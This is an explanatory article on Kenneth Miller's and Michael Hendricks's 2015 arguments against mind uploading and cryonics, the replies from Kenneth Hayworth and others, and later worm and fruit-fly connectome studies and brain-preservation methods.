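# Neuroscientists who doubt mind uploading: Kenneth Miller, Michael Hendricks and the replies to them

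## What did Miller and Hendricks claim in 2015, and what did they concede?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure for transferring a particular person's mind to a computer by scanning the brain in fine detail, building a working model from the scan, and running that model. In autumn 2015, two neuroscientists argued in the general press that nobody should count on it. Michael Hendricks of McGill University, who studies a roundworm, published "The False Science of Cryonics" in MIT Technology Review on 15 September. Kenneth Miller of Columbia University, who models brain circuits, followed on 11 October with "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?" in The New York Times.

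A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with trillions of connections among them, according to GE's *Could we upload a brain to a computer*. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. When a pulse reaches a synapse, it usually releases a chemical that causes a small electrical response in the second neuron. The size of that response is the synapse's strength, which changes with learning and with the synapse's activity a moment earlier.

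Connectomics is the attempt to map these connections. In the usual method, as Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The product is a connectome, a word that caused a good deal of confusion in 2015 because people used it in two senses. In the narrow sense it is a wiring diagram showing which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. In the broad sense it is a structural map, meaning everything an expert could infer from the images using general knowledge about each type of cell.

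Zanichelli and colleagues also separate simulation from emulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if you ask about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Whole brain emulation is the attempt to emulate an entire brain, and mind uploading is the attempt to emulate a particular person's brain.

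Cryonics is the storage of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope of later revival. It is separate from uploading. Some customers hope that a future computer will run their minds, while others hope that future medicine will repair their stored brains.

### Kim Suozzi and the hopes pinned on connectomics

The story of Kim Suozzi, a young woman who chose cryonics, prompted Hendricks's article. She was finishing degrees in psychology and linguistics, and hoped to study neuroscience, when doctors found an aggressive brain cancer in March 2011. The *Case Summary* from Alcor, the Arizona company that preserved her, describes what followed. In August 2012 she learned that she probably had three to six months left. She appealed for money on Reddit, and about 200 people contributed. TheBlaze's *She Was 99 Percent Certain She Was Going to Die* (2015) gives her target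 as $80,000. She moved close to Alcor, refused food and fluids near the end, and died on 17 January 2013, aged 23. Alcor preserved her brain the same day. She had called the plan a better bet than decomposing or cremation, and had described revival as an "off-chance".

Amy Harmon told the story in The New York Times in September 2015, and her article set off a wide debate. She quoted Kenneth Hayworth at length. He is a neuroscientist who images brain tissue and the president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offers a prize for preserving a whole brain's synaptic circuitry. He had argued for years for preservation followed by uploading, and in *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) he called it a cure for death.

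Connectomics gave such hopes some scientific credibility, though not always with its practitioners' approval. Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release* describes the position of Sebastian Seung, whose book *Connectome* did much to popularise the field. Seung had suggested in a TED talk that connectomics might one day test whether cryonics could work, and he sat on an advisory board of Hayworth's foundation. But his book describes cryonics as "closer to religion than to science", and he complained that transhumanists counted him as working for their cause whether or not he believed in it.

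Fewer people thought a wiring diagram would be enough than Hendricks's article suggests. Two days before it appeared, the Brain Preservation Foundation wrote in *A courageous story of brain preservation*, its comment on the Suozzi story, that most advocates of uploading expected to need some of the molecular detail at synapses as well.

### Hendricks's argument

Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics*, a hostile blog post, reproduces long passages of the article. Business Insider India's *The industry that froze a 23-year-old woman's head is peddling 'snake oil,'* (2015) quotes a few more. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

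1. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, all 302 neurons of it, for about thirty years. It does not suffice to simulate the worm.
2. What the diagram lacks is the molecular state of the synapses and of the membranes around them. A synapse is a machine of thousands of proteins, and the same connections can work very differently depending on which chemical signals are present.
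3. This state is particular to the person. Its details do not average out in a large brain, and they are what engrams, the physical traces of memories, consist of.
4. Nobody can now preserve that state in a dead brain or read it back out.
5. So revival is a false hope, and those who profit from selling it deserve "anger and contempt".

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 could both be true and do little harm to uploading if every synapse of a given type behaved in much the same way. Biologists could then measure each type once in living animals and fill in the values for any brain whose structure they had mapped. Hayworth made this argument in *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, the day after Hendricks published. He replied that the worm is hard to simulate because nobody yet knows enough about how its types of neuron and synapse function,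 and that the case for uploading assumes decades of side experiments to find out. He asked whether Hendricks thought that, even with that knowledge, an expert could not tell from an individual worm's structural map whether it had learned to avoid a smell.

Robert McIntyre, who was developing a preservation method, joined the exchange to point out that Hendricks used "connectome" to mean the wiring diagram, while Hayworth used it to mean the structural map. McIntyre agreed that the wiring diagram would not be enough, and asked what the structural map would miss.

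In his answer to Hayworth, Hendricks retreated from step 3 to a much weaker and more defensible claim. The article had stated flatly that engrams consist of molecular details, but he now called this an open question, writing that engrams are "probably diverse and many could be non-structural". He mentioned one kind of learning in worms that seems to work by moving a receptor molecule to certain synapses, and conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had used an electron microscope to check whether anything visible changes too.

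Hendricks was also clearer in his reply than in the article about what he took to be possible. In the article, he granted that preserving the molecular state "might be theoretically possible", but added that the technology to do so "does not yet exist even in principle", which most likely means that nobody has even a design for it. Hayworth took him to be declaring uploading impossible, understandably, since he also placed reanimation and simulation "beyond the promise of technology". Hendricks replied that simulating the worm is possible in principle, that the connectome alone is not enough for it, and that he had not dismissed any future technology. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, but the reply is the better guide to his considered view because he was answering a direct challenge.

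Hendricks explained that he was criticising only commercial services that use speculative science to seem legitimate. He had been irritated by press coverage of a robot that ran on a loose model of the worm's wiring, with largely random settings, which some outlets had reported as a successful upload. He did not object to research on preserving tissue. He compared it to colonising Mars, which he wrote was a fine thing to work on, although anyone selling tickets in 2015 was "full of shit".

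Hayworth mostly agreed with Hendricks about the selling of cryonics. He wanted Alcor and similar companies to stop offering services until they could show in animals that their procedures preserve the brain's fine structure, and he thought nobody should pay $80,000 without such evidence. So they disagreed less about practice than the tone of either piece suggests.

Defenders of cryonics answered the Mars comparison by saying that a ticket to Mars is worthless if no ship leaves in the buyer's lifetime, whereas the point of cryonics is to wait. One commenter under Hayworth's reply observed that if companies had to master revival before preserving anybody, nobody would still need preserving. This is fair, but it doesn't address step 4, because waiting helps only if the stored brain still holds what a future technician would need.

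Alcor's *Cryonics is not Mind Uploading* objected on different grounds, saying that the company is a non-profit and mainly hopes to revive people by repairing the original brain at the molecular level, without a computer. These points answer some of Hendricks's rhetoric, but they don't answer step 4 either, because repairing the brain would require the lost molecular state just as much as uploading it would.

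Ralph Merkle, an advocate of cryonics, pressed Hendricks by email for published evidence that cryonics offers false hope. According to Merkle's *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?*, Hendricks eventually sent a link to the Brain Preservation Foundation's website and remarked that one of the last good things people do for future generations is "getting out of the way". Merkle concluded that the simplest explanation for the absence of published objections is that cryonics works. This is a poor inference, since the lack of papers may only mean that few scientists have bothered to study it. But the emails show that Hendricks's certainty about "false hope" rested on his own judgement of the biology, and partly on his feelings about death, rather than on a body of studies.

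### Would an upload be the same person?

Hendricks's second objection was that even if the technology worked, the result would be "a new person who is like you", whose experiences you could not share. Being conscious in two places at once defies intuition, so it is simpler to count two conscious beings.

An exasperated Hayworth argued that if someone copied the software and memory of the robot R2-D2 into a new body, nobody would worry about whether it was the same robot, and that people are evolved biological robots. In his thought experiment, you and an exact copy of you wake up in separate, identical rooms, and someone picks one of the rooms at random and blows it up. He held that for a materialist the situation is perfectly symmetrical. He regarded insisting that it matters enormously whether the original or the copy dies as vitalism, the belief that living things contain some ingredient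 beyond physics and chemistry.

Hendricks accepted that he and the replica would be equally real and conscious, and that each would still rather not be the one blown up. He attributed this preference to the instinct for self-preservation that evolution has given both of them, and wrote that it doesn't require vitalism. He added that thought experiments that rely on many counterfactuals are a poor guide to what technology will do.

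Hendricks has the better argument in this exchange, though it establishes less than it might seem to. The symmetry shows that the original has no special ingredient, but not that either death would be no loss, since both parties could have everything to lose. Hayworth compared the pair to two laptops that hold the same data and cannot read each other's memory, so he too counts two separate streams of experience. The two men disagree about whether survival requires this particular stream to continue, or only some stream with your memories and character. The Brain Preservation Foundation cites the philosopher Derek Parfit in support of Hayworth, but Parfit's position was a little different from the one it describes. He held that psychological continuity, not strict identity, is what matters in survival.

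The two rooms are also an odd model for mind uploading. According to the commentary in SelfAwarePatterns' *The feasibility of mind uploading* (2015), the first uploads will probably destroy the brain they scan, leaving no original in the other room. The question would then be whether the survivor is a continuation of the dead person or a successor with the same memories.

Whether an emulation would be you doesn't affect whether engineers can build one. They might build a flawless emulation that is a different person, and even if an emulation would be you, they might not manage to build it.

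### Miller's argument

Miller left personal identity aside and wrote about what an emulation would need to contain. Much of his text survives in quotation in Freethought Blogs' *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), by the biologist PZ Myers, and Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain* summarises it in order. His steps were these:

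1. A wiring diagram of a whole human brain is far off. The best achievement at the time was a speck of tissue with 1,700 synapses, and a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many.
2. The diagram would be only a first step. It might give an average strength for each connection, but the actual strength shifts within thousandths of a second to tens of seconds as signals arrive, and over minutes to years as the brain learns. The details differ from synapse to synapse.
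3. Behind those shifts lies molecular machinery, with over 1,000 different proteins in each synapse. It may also set how readily the synapse will change in future, which current theories of memory require.
4. An emulation would need this detail, and probably no method of the day could preserve it in a dead brain.
5. So uploading is very remote, and will not bring anyone back to life in the foreseeable future.

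Miller compared using a single fixed strength for a synapse to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports. Two synapses could have the same average strength over a burst of pulses even if one responds strongly to the first pulse and weakly to the rest, while the other starts weakly and builds up. The first signals to the next neuron that something has just begun, and the second that something has been going on for a while.

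The Brain Preservation Foundation answered two weeks later in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). It replied that existing models of neurons already include far more than one fixed strength per synapse, and that future models could add whatever else proves necessary, including the brainstem chemicals and hormones that Miller had also mentioned. This partly misses his point, which is that it is difficult to find the right values for each synapse in one particular brain. Miller builds such models for a living and did not doubt that equations can describe a changing synapse. The foundation's stronger reply was that brains are noisy and redundant, so they are unlikely to depend on the exact state of individual molecules. If brains tolerate a lot of error, rough values might be enough.

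Myers agreed with Miller but thought an argument from complexity alone was vulnerable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had already replied that technology tends to catch up with complexity. Myers thought specificity was the deeper problem. The copy must be nearly exact, he argued, because a brain can have the right complexity and still be someone else's. This is close to Hendricks's third step.

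Miller conceded at the outset that he saw no reason in principle why uploading could not happen "someday, in the very far future", though he noted that philosophers dispute this. His time estimates concern different things. His figure for the wiring diagram alone was "centuries", which he labelled a "wild guess". He gave no number for preserving a brain in enough detail, only "a very long time". The most quoted phrase, "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now", refers to when some civilisation might be able to upload the person whose brain had been preserved. In its reply, the foundation treated this guess at a date as a claim about how long an emulation project could take, and contrasted it with Hayworth's picture of a moon shot lasting decades. Miller offered no calculation for the date or for the centuries.

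## Can a brain's activity be worked out from its wiring?

Miller and Hendricks both thought that a wiring diagram falls far short of an emulation, but they stressed different gaps. Miller was concerned about the numbers attached to the diagram. Freethought Blogs quotes an air-traffic comparison that illustrates this. If two routes each carry twenty flights a day, one might run a plane every hour or so while the other sends all twenty early in the morning. A table of daily averages has the same entry for both, even though the difference matters to a passenger who changes planes at noon.

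### Two synapses with the same strength

The standard depletion model of short-term plasticity, meaning changes in synaptic strength over milliseconds to tens of seconds, turns this into arithmetic. A synapse keeps a store of chemical transmitter ready for release. Let R be the fraction of the store that is full, U the fraction of the available transmitter that each signal releases, and A the response that releasing a full store all at once would cause. Then:

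response = A · U · R

Each signal leaves R(1 − U) in the store, which then refills gradually with a time constant τ. If the next signal arrives after a gap of Δt, it finds:

R(next) = 1 − (1 − R(1 − U)) · exp(−Δt/τ)

Now take two synapses with τ = 800 ms, start both with full stores, and send signals 10 ms apart.

| Signal | High-release synapse (U = 0.5, A = 2) | Low-release synapse (U = 0.1, A = 10) |
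|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| After many | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The high-release synapse uses up half its store on the first signal, and 10 ms is far too short for it to refill. By the third signal, its response is less than a third of the other synapse's. But if the signals came five seconds apart, both stores would refill almost completely, and both synapses would respond with almost exactly 1 every time. An experimenter who tested them only with isolated signals would measure the same strength in both.

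This model covers only synapses that weaken with use. In synapses that strengthen with use, U rises for a while after each signal, so the model needs at least one more number. A computer can easily handle a few numbers per synapse, but finding their values is again difficult because nobody can send a signal through a synapse in a dead brain and measure the response.

Miller also had doubts about the rest of the neuron. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites. In a passage that the Brain Preservation Foundation quotes, Miller wrote that dendrites and synapses "are constantly adapting". Some of this adaptation is learning, and some keeps the brain stable and prevents seizures. Miller also mentioned the neuromodulators from the brainstem that govern sleep and attention. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change the behaviour of many neurons or synapses at once.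 They can change U across a whole region, so even a perfect list of U values would describe the brain in only one state.

Neuromodulators are probably the easier of these problems for emulation, at least in principle, because they act on whole classes of cells, which biologists can study in living animals. Studying a class would not reveal the values that differ from one synapse to the next.

### The worm and the retina

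Hendricks based his argument on *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring diagram had not led to a working simulation in thirty years. He wrote that "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic neuroanatomy", a sentence readers quoted in Ruzeil's 2015 LessWrong thread. He argued that a synapse in the diagram shows that two neurons may affect each other, but "little or nothing about the nature of this relationship".

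Hayworth blamed gaps in knowledge of the worm's cells, which he expected side experiments to fill. The worm is a less favourable test than it sounds because its neurons are tiny and hard to record from electrically. Biologists knew rather little about how those neurons behaved, even though the worm's anatomy was famous.

Hayworth offered the retina as a case where neuroscientists knew much more. Light-sensitive cells there pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, which send them on to the brain. Some ganglion cells respond when light falls on the centre of their patch of the image, and others when the centre goes dark. Hayworth argued that an expert could tell which was which from electron microscope images alone.

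The anatomy supports his point. Both kinds of bipolar cell receive the same transmitter from the light-sensitive cells, but one kind has a different receptor that inverts the signal. A graph of connections alone would not show this. However, the two kinds end at different depths in the retina, so anyone who can see a cell's shape can look up its receptor and work out what it does. Hayworth added that simulations of the retina, built on the statistics of coarser maps, had existed for two decades.

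This is a good answer to "little or nothing", but the retina is a favourable case. Physiologists had spent decades recording from these cells before anyone could work out their function from a picture, and all cells of a given type share the same preference for light or dark. An emulation of a person would also need to capture the differences between cells of the same type. Hayworth himself concluded only that the structural map "may be sufficient" given the neuroscience of 2100 or 2200.

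The retina also illustrates Robert McIntyre's point that Hendricks and Hayworth meant different things by "connectome". In McIntyre's example, researchers can tell a neuron's type from its three-dimensional shape, and can tell from its type that its synapses are excitatory, so the images contain information about molecules that are not visible in them.

His diagnosis settles one dispute, since nobody in the exchange believed that the bare graph was enough. It doesn't settle the main one, which is whether images and general knowledge are enough to determine how each synapse behaves. Hayworth's broad definition assumes complete general knowledge of neurons. The map's content therefore grows with every discovery, so nobody in 2015 could have shown that such a map was insufficient. Researchers could test narrower claims, however, and have since done so.

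### Reading a synapse's strength from its size

*Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes earlier recordings from pairs of neurons in rat cortex. The strength of the response varied 20-fold from pair to pair and depended only weakly on the number of synapses between the two neurons. Simulations suggested that most of the variation came from differences in the probability of releasing transmitter.

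The size of a synapse is a better guide to its strength. Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex. They triggered one neuron, measured the response in the other, and filled both with dye. They then found every apparent contact under a light microscope and examined each one with an electron microscope. Synaptic strength increased linearly with size. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, the team expected the result to let researchers estimate strengths from images and simulate the flow of information through a mapped circuit.

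That supports Hayworth's 2015 claim that electron microscope images reveal much more than whether a synapse exists. It does less to answer Miller, because both synapses in the worked example respond to a first signal with a strength of 1. If size tracks only that response, they will look the same size, and an emulation that gave them the same behaviour would go wrong within 10 ms. Holler and colleagues also found that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average, which makes it more complicated than in the old textbook view, in which a synapse releases one packet of transmitter at a time.

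General knowledge might fill the gap if each type of connection had its own characteristic short-term plasticity. Researchers measure this plasticity by stimulating the incoming fibre twice in quick succession and dividing the second response by the first. In the worked example, the ratios would be 0.51 and 0.90. *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute to neuronal spike* reports such ratios, along with strengths, for connections in mouse cortex. This is the kind of side experiment Hayworth had in mind. The ratios depend on cell type, but synapses of one type still differ from each other, and how much of that difference an emulation could ignore is unknown.

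### Testing the worm's wiring against its signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) later ran a much better test on Hendricks's worm, reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms so that they could switch on individual neurons with light and see neural activity as a glow. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, and watched the others. Across 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. By their strict criteria, 1,310 pairs were functionally connected, meaning that stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, by whatever route.

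They then built a model from the anatomy, taking the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram and guessing from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored below 0, which is worse than predicting the average response every time. Agreement improved but was still poor when they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the diagram.

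Part of the trouble was that some signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. When Randi and colleagues stimulated a neuron called RID, three types of neuron responded strongly, though none is directly connected to it. In mutant worms that largely cannot release neuropeptides, the responses shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, some in under a second, and considered 53 a lower bound.

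The result has limitations. The engineered worms crawled at about a fifth of the normal speed or less, and the team immobilised them for the recordings. The anatomical model relied on assumptions about timing that may have been wrong. Signalling by drifting neuropeptides suits a tiny animal, but it may be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain.

The wiring of the worm *C. elegans* mostly does not show which neurons work together. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, sorted the same 188 head neurons into groups, once by wiring and once by measured signals. The wiring gave 20 groups and the signals gave six, with little overlap except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, whose neurons have only two connections to the rest of the network. The best-connected neurons also mostly differed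 between the wiring and the signals.

A second analysis by the same laboratory, described in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, complicates what looks like very good evidence for Hendricks. Matthew Creamer and colleagues trained a model on part of the signal atlas, restricted it to the connections in the real wiring diagram, and used it to predict the rest of the atlas. It did well, even for many pairs of neurons with no direct connection, because it used indirect routes between them. It did poorly with a scrambled diagram or none. Andrew Leifer, who runs the laboratory, concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

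The worm's wiring holds a great deal of information about its activity, but researchers have needed recordings from living worms to extract it. This is closer to Hayworth's view than to the sentence in Hendricks's article, and it fits the milder position Hendricks took in his reply to Hayworth.

Separate experiments have also begun to supply information missing from the wiring diagram. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) drafted a map of the worm's neuropeptide signalling by combining anatomy, gene activity and laboratory tests of which receptors respond to which neuropeptides.

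Every worm has a neuron called RID in the same place, so a measurement of it in one worm applies, at least roughly, to others. Individual neurons in one person's cortex have no counterparts in another's, so measurements could carry over only between neurons of the same type.

The newest models of the worm still cover only part of its nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, from December 2025, covers a core set of neurons that control crawling. Without any input, the simulated network settled into a state that favoured moving forward. Other researchers had also found this bias in the worm's network.

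### How much recording would a model need?

In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how many neuron recordings might be needed, along with the wiring, to work out a network's activity. They used artificial networks, whose activity they already knew. They gave a second network the same wiring as the first, without specifying the properties of its neurons, and trained it to do the same task. It often did the task with quite different internal activity. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the first network's neurons, the activity of the other neurons usually matched too.

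This is encouraging for anyone modelling a living animal, but it helps much less with a brain preserved after death, unless someone made the recordings beforehand. Real brains are also messier than the artificial networks, whose equations the researchers chose themselves.

Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, and their 2025 report lists inferring function directly from structure as an unsolved challenge. They warn that when researchers only observe a brain's activity, more than one set of values for a model often fits the data, so they also need to disturb individual neurons and measure the effects, as Randi's team did. They also note that most models still leave out neuromodulation. Collecting molecular information along with structure may help. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and it keeps molecular labels that electron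 microscopy mostly lacks. A map made this way would go beyond even Hayworth's definition and supply some of the detail that Hendricks said was missing.

### The fly models and the "uploaded" fly

The best evidence that simple wiring models can work comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, and several colleagues published a model of the whole adult fly brain. According to Futurism, it has 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits.

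According to the summary quoted in *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, activating the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones the fly needs to begin feeding. The model also identified the circuit for grooming the antennae.

These predictions came from a model that gave each connection one fixed strength, which Miller had said would not be enough. His argument therefore needs to be limited, because fixed strengths can show which neurons matter in short, inborn circuits. But the model leaves out short-term plasticity, neuromodulators, electrical connections between neurons, spontaneous firing and learning, so there is no reason to expect it to reproduce what a particular fly has learned.

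In March 2026 this model became the basis of a much bigger claim. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the start-up Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, the fly walks around a sandpit looking for pieces of banana and stops to groom itself, next to an animated brain captioned "simultaneous brain emulation". Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation research, says Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the posts.

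Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more careful. It called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" and credited the wiring map and the brain models to other groups. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the new part was the link between the brain model and the body, which Eon had not released at the time. Hayworth, a longtime supporter of uploading, called the video misleading.

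Even a flawless demonstration could not have shown that Eon had uploaded the particular fly whose wiring it used. That wiring came from a single female whose brain was imaged under a microscope years earlier, without anyone first recording its activity, so the virtual fly could be compared only with flies in general. Zanichelli and colleagues describe data on structure and function from the same individual as exceptionally rare. Without such data, nobody can check whether a model reproduces one animal or only what is typical of its species.

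Another round followed in September 2026, when the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system. The map covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, which reports that programmers promptly connected it to the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Someone else had it playing Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one track, could not play any others, and made little use of its visual input.

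## Can a dead brain keep the detail that makes a person?

Nobody can record from a dead brain, so any information an emulation needs about a particular person has to survive in the tissue. How hard that is depends on how fine the detail must be. Hendricks thought it had to be molecular. According to a passage that readers quoted in Ruzeil's thread, he thought the details that would not average out included chemical modifications, states of gene regulation and the placement of molecular complexes inside cells.

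Myers thought the requirements were even stricter. On Freethought Blogs he wrote that technicians would have to freeze the brain in an instant, capture the state of every molecule, build the copy while nothing in it reacts, and then start all of it at once. A commenter objected that a copy need only be as close to you as the person who wakes up is to the person who went to sleep. Myers rejected the comparison but allowed that there might be some "slop". He thought that if the synapses were all within a tenth of a micron of their original positions and the ion concentrations were nearly right, the result might be roughly you, in the state you'd be in after a nearly fatal electric shock, a fall from a building and a hammer blow to the head. He doubted that anyone would achieve even that much accuracy.

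Surgery gives a reason to think Myers asked for too much. In deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons chill a patient and stop the blood flow, which can leave the brain electrically silent. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, point out that long-term memories survive this, even though neurons can lose their normal voltage for a long period. So these memories are probably not stored in the exact ion concentrations of a given moment. This evidence doesn't remove anything from Hendricks's list, however, because a modified protein can stay modified in a cold brain.

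The Brain Preservation Foundation's reply, that a noisy and redundant brain is unlikely to depend on individual molecules, has the same gap. Hendricks wrote about distributions of molecules, and a few hundred receptors gathered at one synapse are not an individual molecule. Hayworth (2018) made a better case for averaging in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*. Many models of the cortex are attractor networks, which settle into one of several stored patterns even when the starting pattern is noisy or incomplete. Neurons in such a network inhibit each other, and Hayworth argued that this competition would tend to cancel small errors in the properties of single cells. An emulation could then give every neuron of a type the same density of ion channels, the pores that carry its electrical signals, and still recall the right pattern. This works if the patterns are stored in the synapses, but the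 averaging would erase any memories stored in the ion channels themselves.

Miller's point about history is harder to answer with averages. In the theories he had in mind, a synapse's past activity makes it easier or harder to change, which protects old memories from new ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each new experience has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overwriting a synapse that holds an old memory, and a 1 in 10 chance of overwriting a fresh one. After 100 experiences, about 90% of the old synapses are intact. If every synapse instead has the average chance, about 1 in 20, fewer than 1% of the old ones are intact. An emulation built on averages might start with its memories intact and then lose them as it learned. Large synapses tend to be more stable, so images may contain some of the missing information, but nobody knows how much.

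The foundation had asked which features a customer could accept as a "species average". One of its examples was the perineuronal net, a mesh around some neurons that may regulate how readily they learn. The foundation supposed that you could have your nets replaced with average ones and keep all your memories, losing only your particular aptitude for learning. If Miller's theories are right, you may not be able to lose that aptitude without affecting your memories.

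### The receptor that moves when a worm learns

In his answer to Hayworth, Hendricks gave an example of a memory that may not be structural. It came from a 2014 *Science* paper by Ohno and colleagues, in which worms learned to avoid a taste when a particular form of the insulin receptor moved to certain synapses.

McIntyre guessed that worms which had learned the task would probably look at least slightly different under an electron microscope from worms which hadn't.

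If Hendricks is right that the images show nothing, a structural map is not always enough, but a preserved brain could still hold the memory. The receptors have physically moved, and a fixative that locks proteins in place could hold them there until someone found a way to label them. Hayworth's 2018 paper allows for this possibility. In its fictional account of the year 2098, scientists have found that some memories are hard to decode from structure alone, so they stain several types of ion channel before scanning the brain. The worm is therefore a better argument against reading memories from structure alone than against preserving brains. It also involves a tiny animal and a lesson learned in hours, and a person's memory of a childhood home may be stored quite differently.

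### What 312 neuroscientists thought

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran their survey between August and October 2024. They wrote to 305 people who had published on engrams or related subjects, and 33 replied, or 12.1% of the working addresses. They also wrote to 4,125 people listed in the booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 replied, or 7.3%. They offered the first group $75 each and the second $20.

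None of the three is neutral on brain preservation. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and Andrew McKenzie have published together in favour of preservation. The survey invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have kept it from attracting too many enthusiasts. But more than nine in ten of those invited did not answer, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to opinion in the field.

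On the survey's main question, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". That appears to count strongly against Hendricks's article, but other answers give him more support. A majority also thought that reading out a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The two answers are compatible, since a synapse's strength partly depends on how many receptors it has, but together they imply that the necessary detail is finer than a wiring diagram shows.

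The respondents split more evenly on whether anyone could, in principle, read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain, with 45.6% agreeing and 32.1% disagreeing. The snapshot in the question already included the states of individual biomolecules, so finer detail would not have resolved the doubts. When asked what else might be needed, respondents most often chose a record of changing neural activity, which no method of preservation can supply after death.

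The researchers then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, or ASC, which fixes a brain chemically before cooling it. Assuming that the procedure had gone perfectly, the median respondent gave a 41% chance that the brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered near 10% and 75%, so few respondents may have held the median view. The median chance that someone could emulate the animal from such a brain was 40% with only general knowledge of its cell types, and 62% with recordings from the same animal before death. Emulation should need far more information than decoding a few memories, so the nearly equal figures of 41% and 40% suggest that many respondents were expressing a general attitude to the idea.

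The median estimate for decoding memories was 30% among engram specialists and 50% in the conference group. There were so few specialists that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Freezing, vitrifying and fixing

When a brain is frozen, ice forms between the cells, draws water out of them and pushes the tissue aside as it grows. Cryonics companies try to avoid this by vitrification, replacing much of the water with antifreeze chemicals called cryoprotectants so that the brain sets as a glass without crystals. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes Alcor's procedure. After legal death, helpers cool the body, inject a blood thinner and compress the chest to keep blood moving. Alcor's team then connects a heart bypass machine, washes out the blood and slowly pumps in the cryoprotectant.

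The blood-brain barrier, the lining that controls what passes from the blood vessels into the brain, lets water out much more easily than it lets most cryoprotectants in, so the brain shrivels. According to Alcor's *Cryonics* (2016), scans show brains shrunken to almost 50% of their natural size. Severe shrinkage is often a sign that the team arrived promptly, because the barrier breaks down when a patient has gone a long time without blood flow, and the brain then shrinks less.

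ASC gets around the barrier by giving up on keeping the brain alive. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy developed it at 21st Century Medicine, a cryobiology company that had also developed Alcor's vitrification solution. In Hayworth's account of how a hospital would do it, the steps are:

1. Surgeons put the patient under general anaesthetic, open the chest and connect a pump to the main blood vessels.
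2. They wash out the blood with an oxygenated solution to prevent clots.
3. Within a minute they switch to glutaraldehyde, which bonds proteins to each other and turns the contents of each cell into a firm mesh. Metabolism stops almost at once, and the patient is dead by any current standard.
4. Over several hours they raise the cryoprotectant to 65% of the solution. A fixed brain can no longer be poisoned, so there is no need to hurry, and a detergent helps the chemicals through the barrier.
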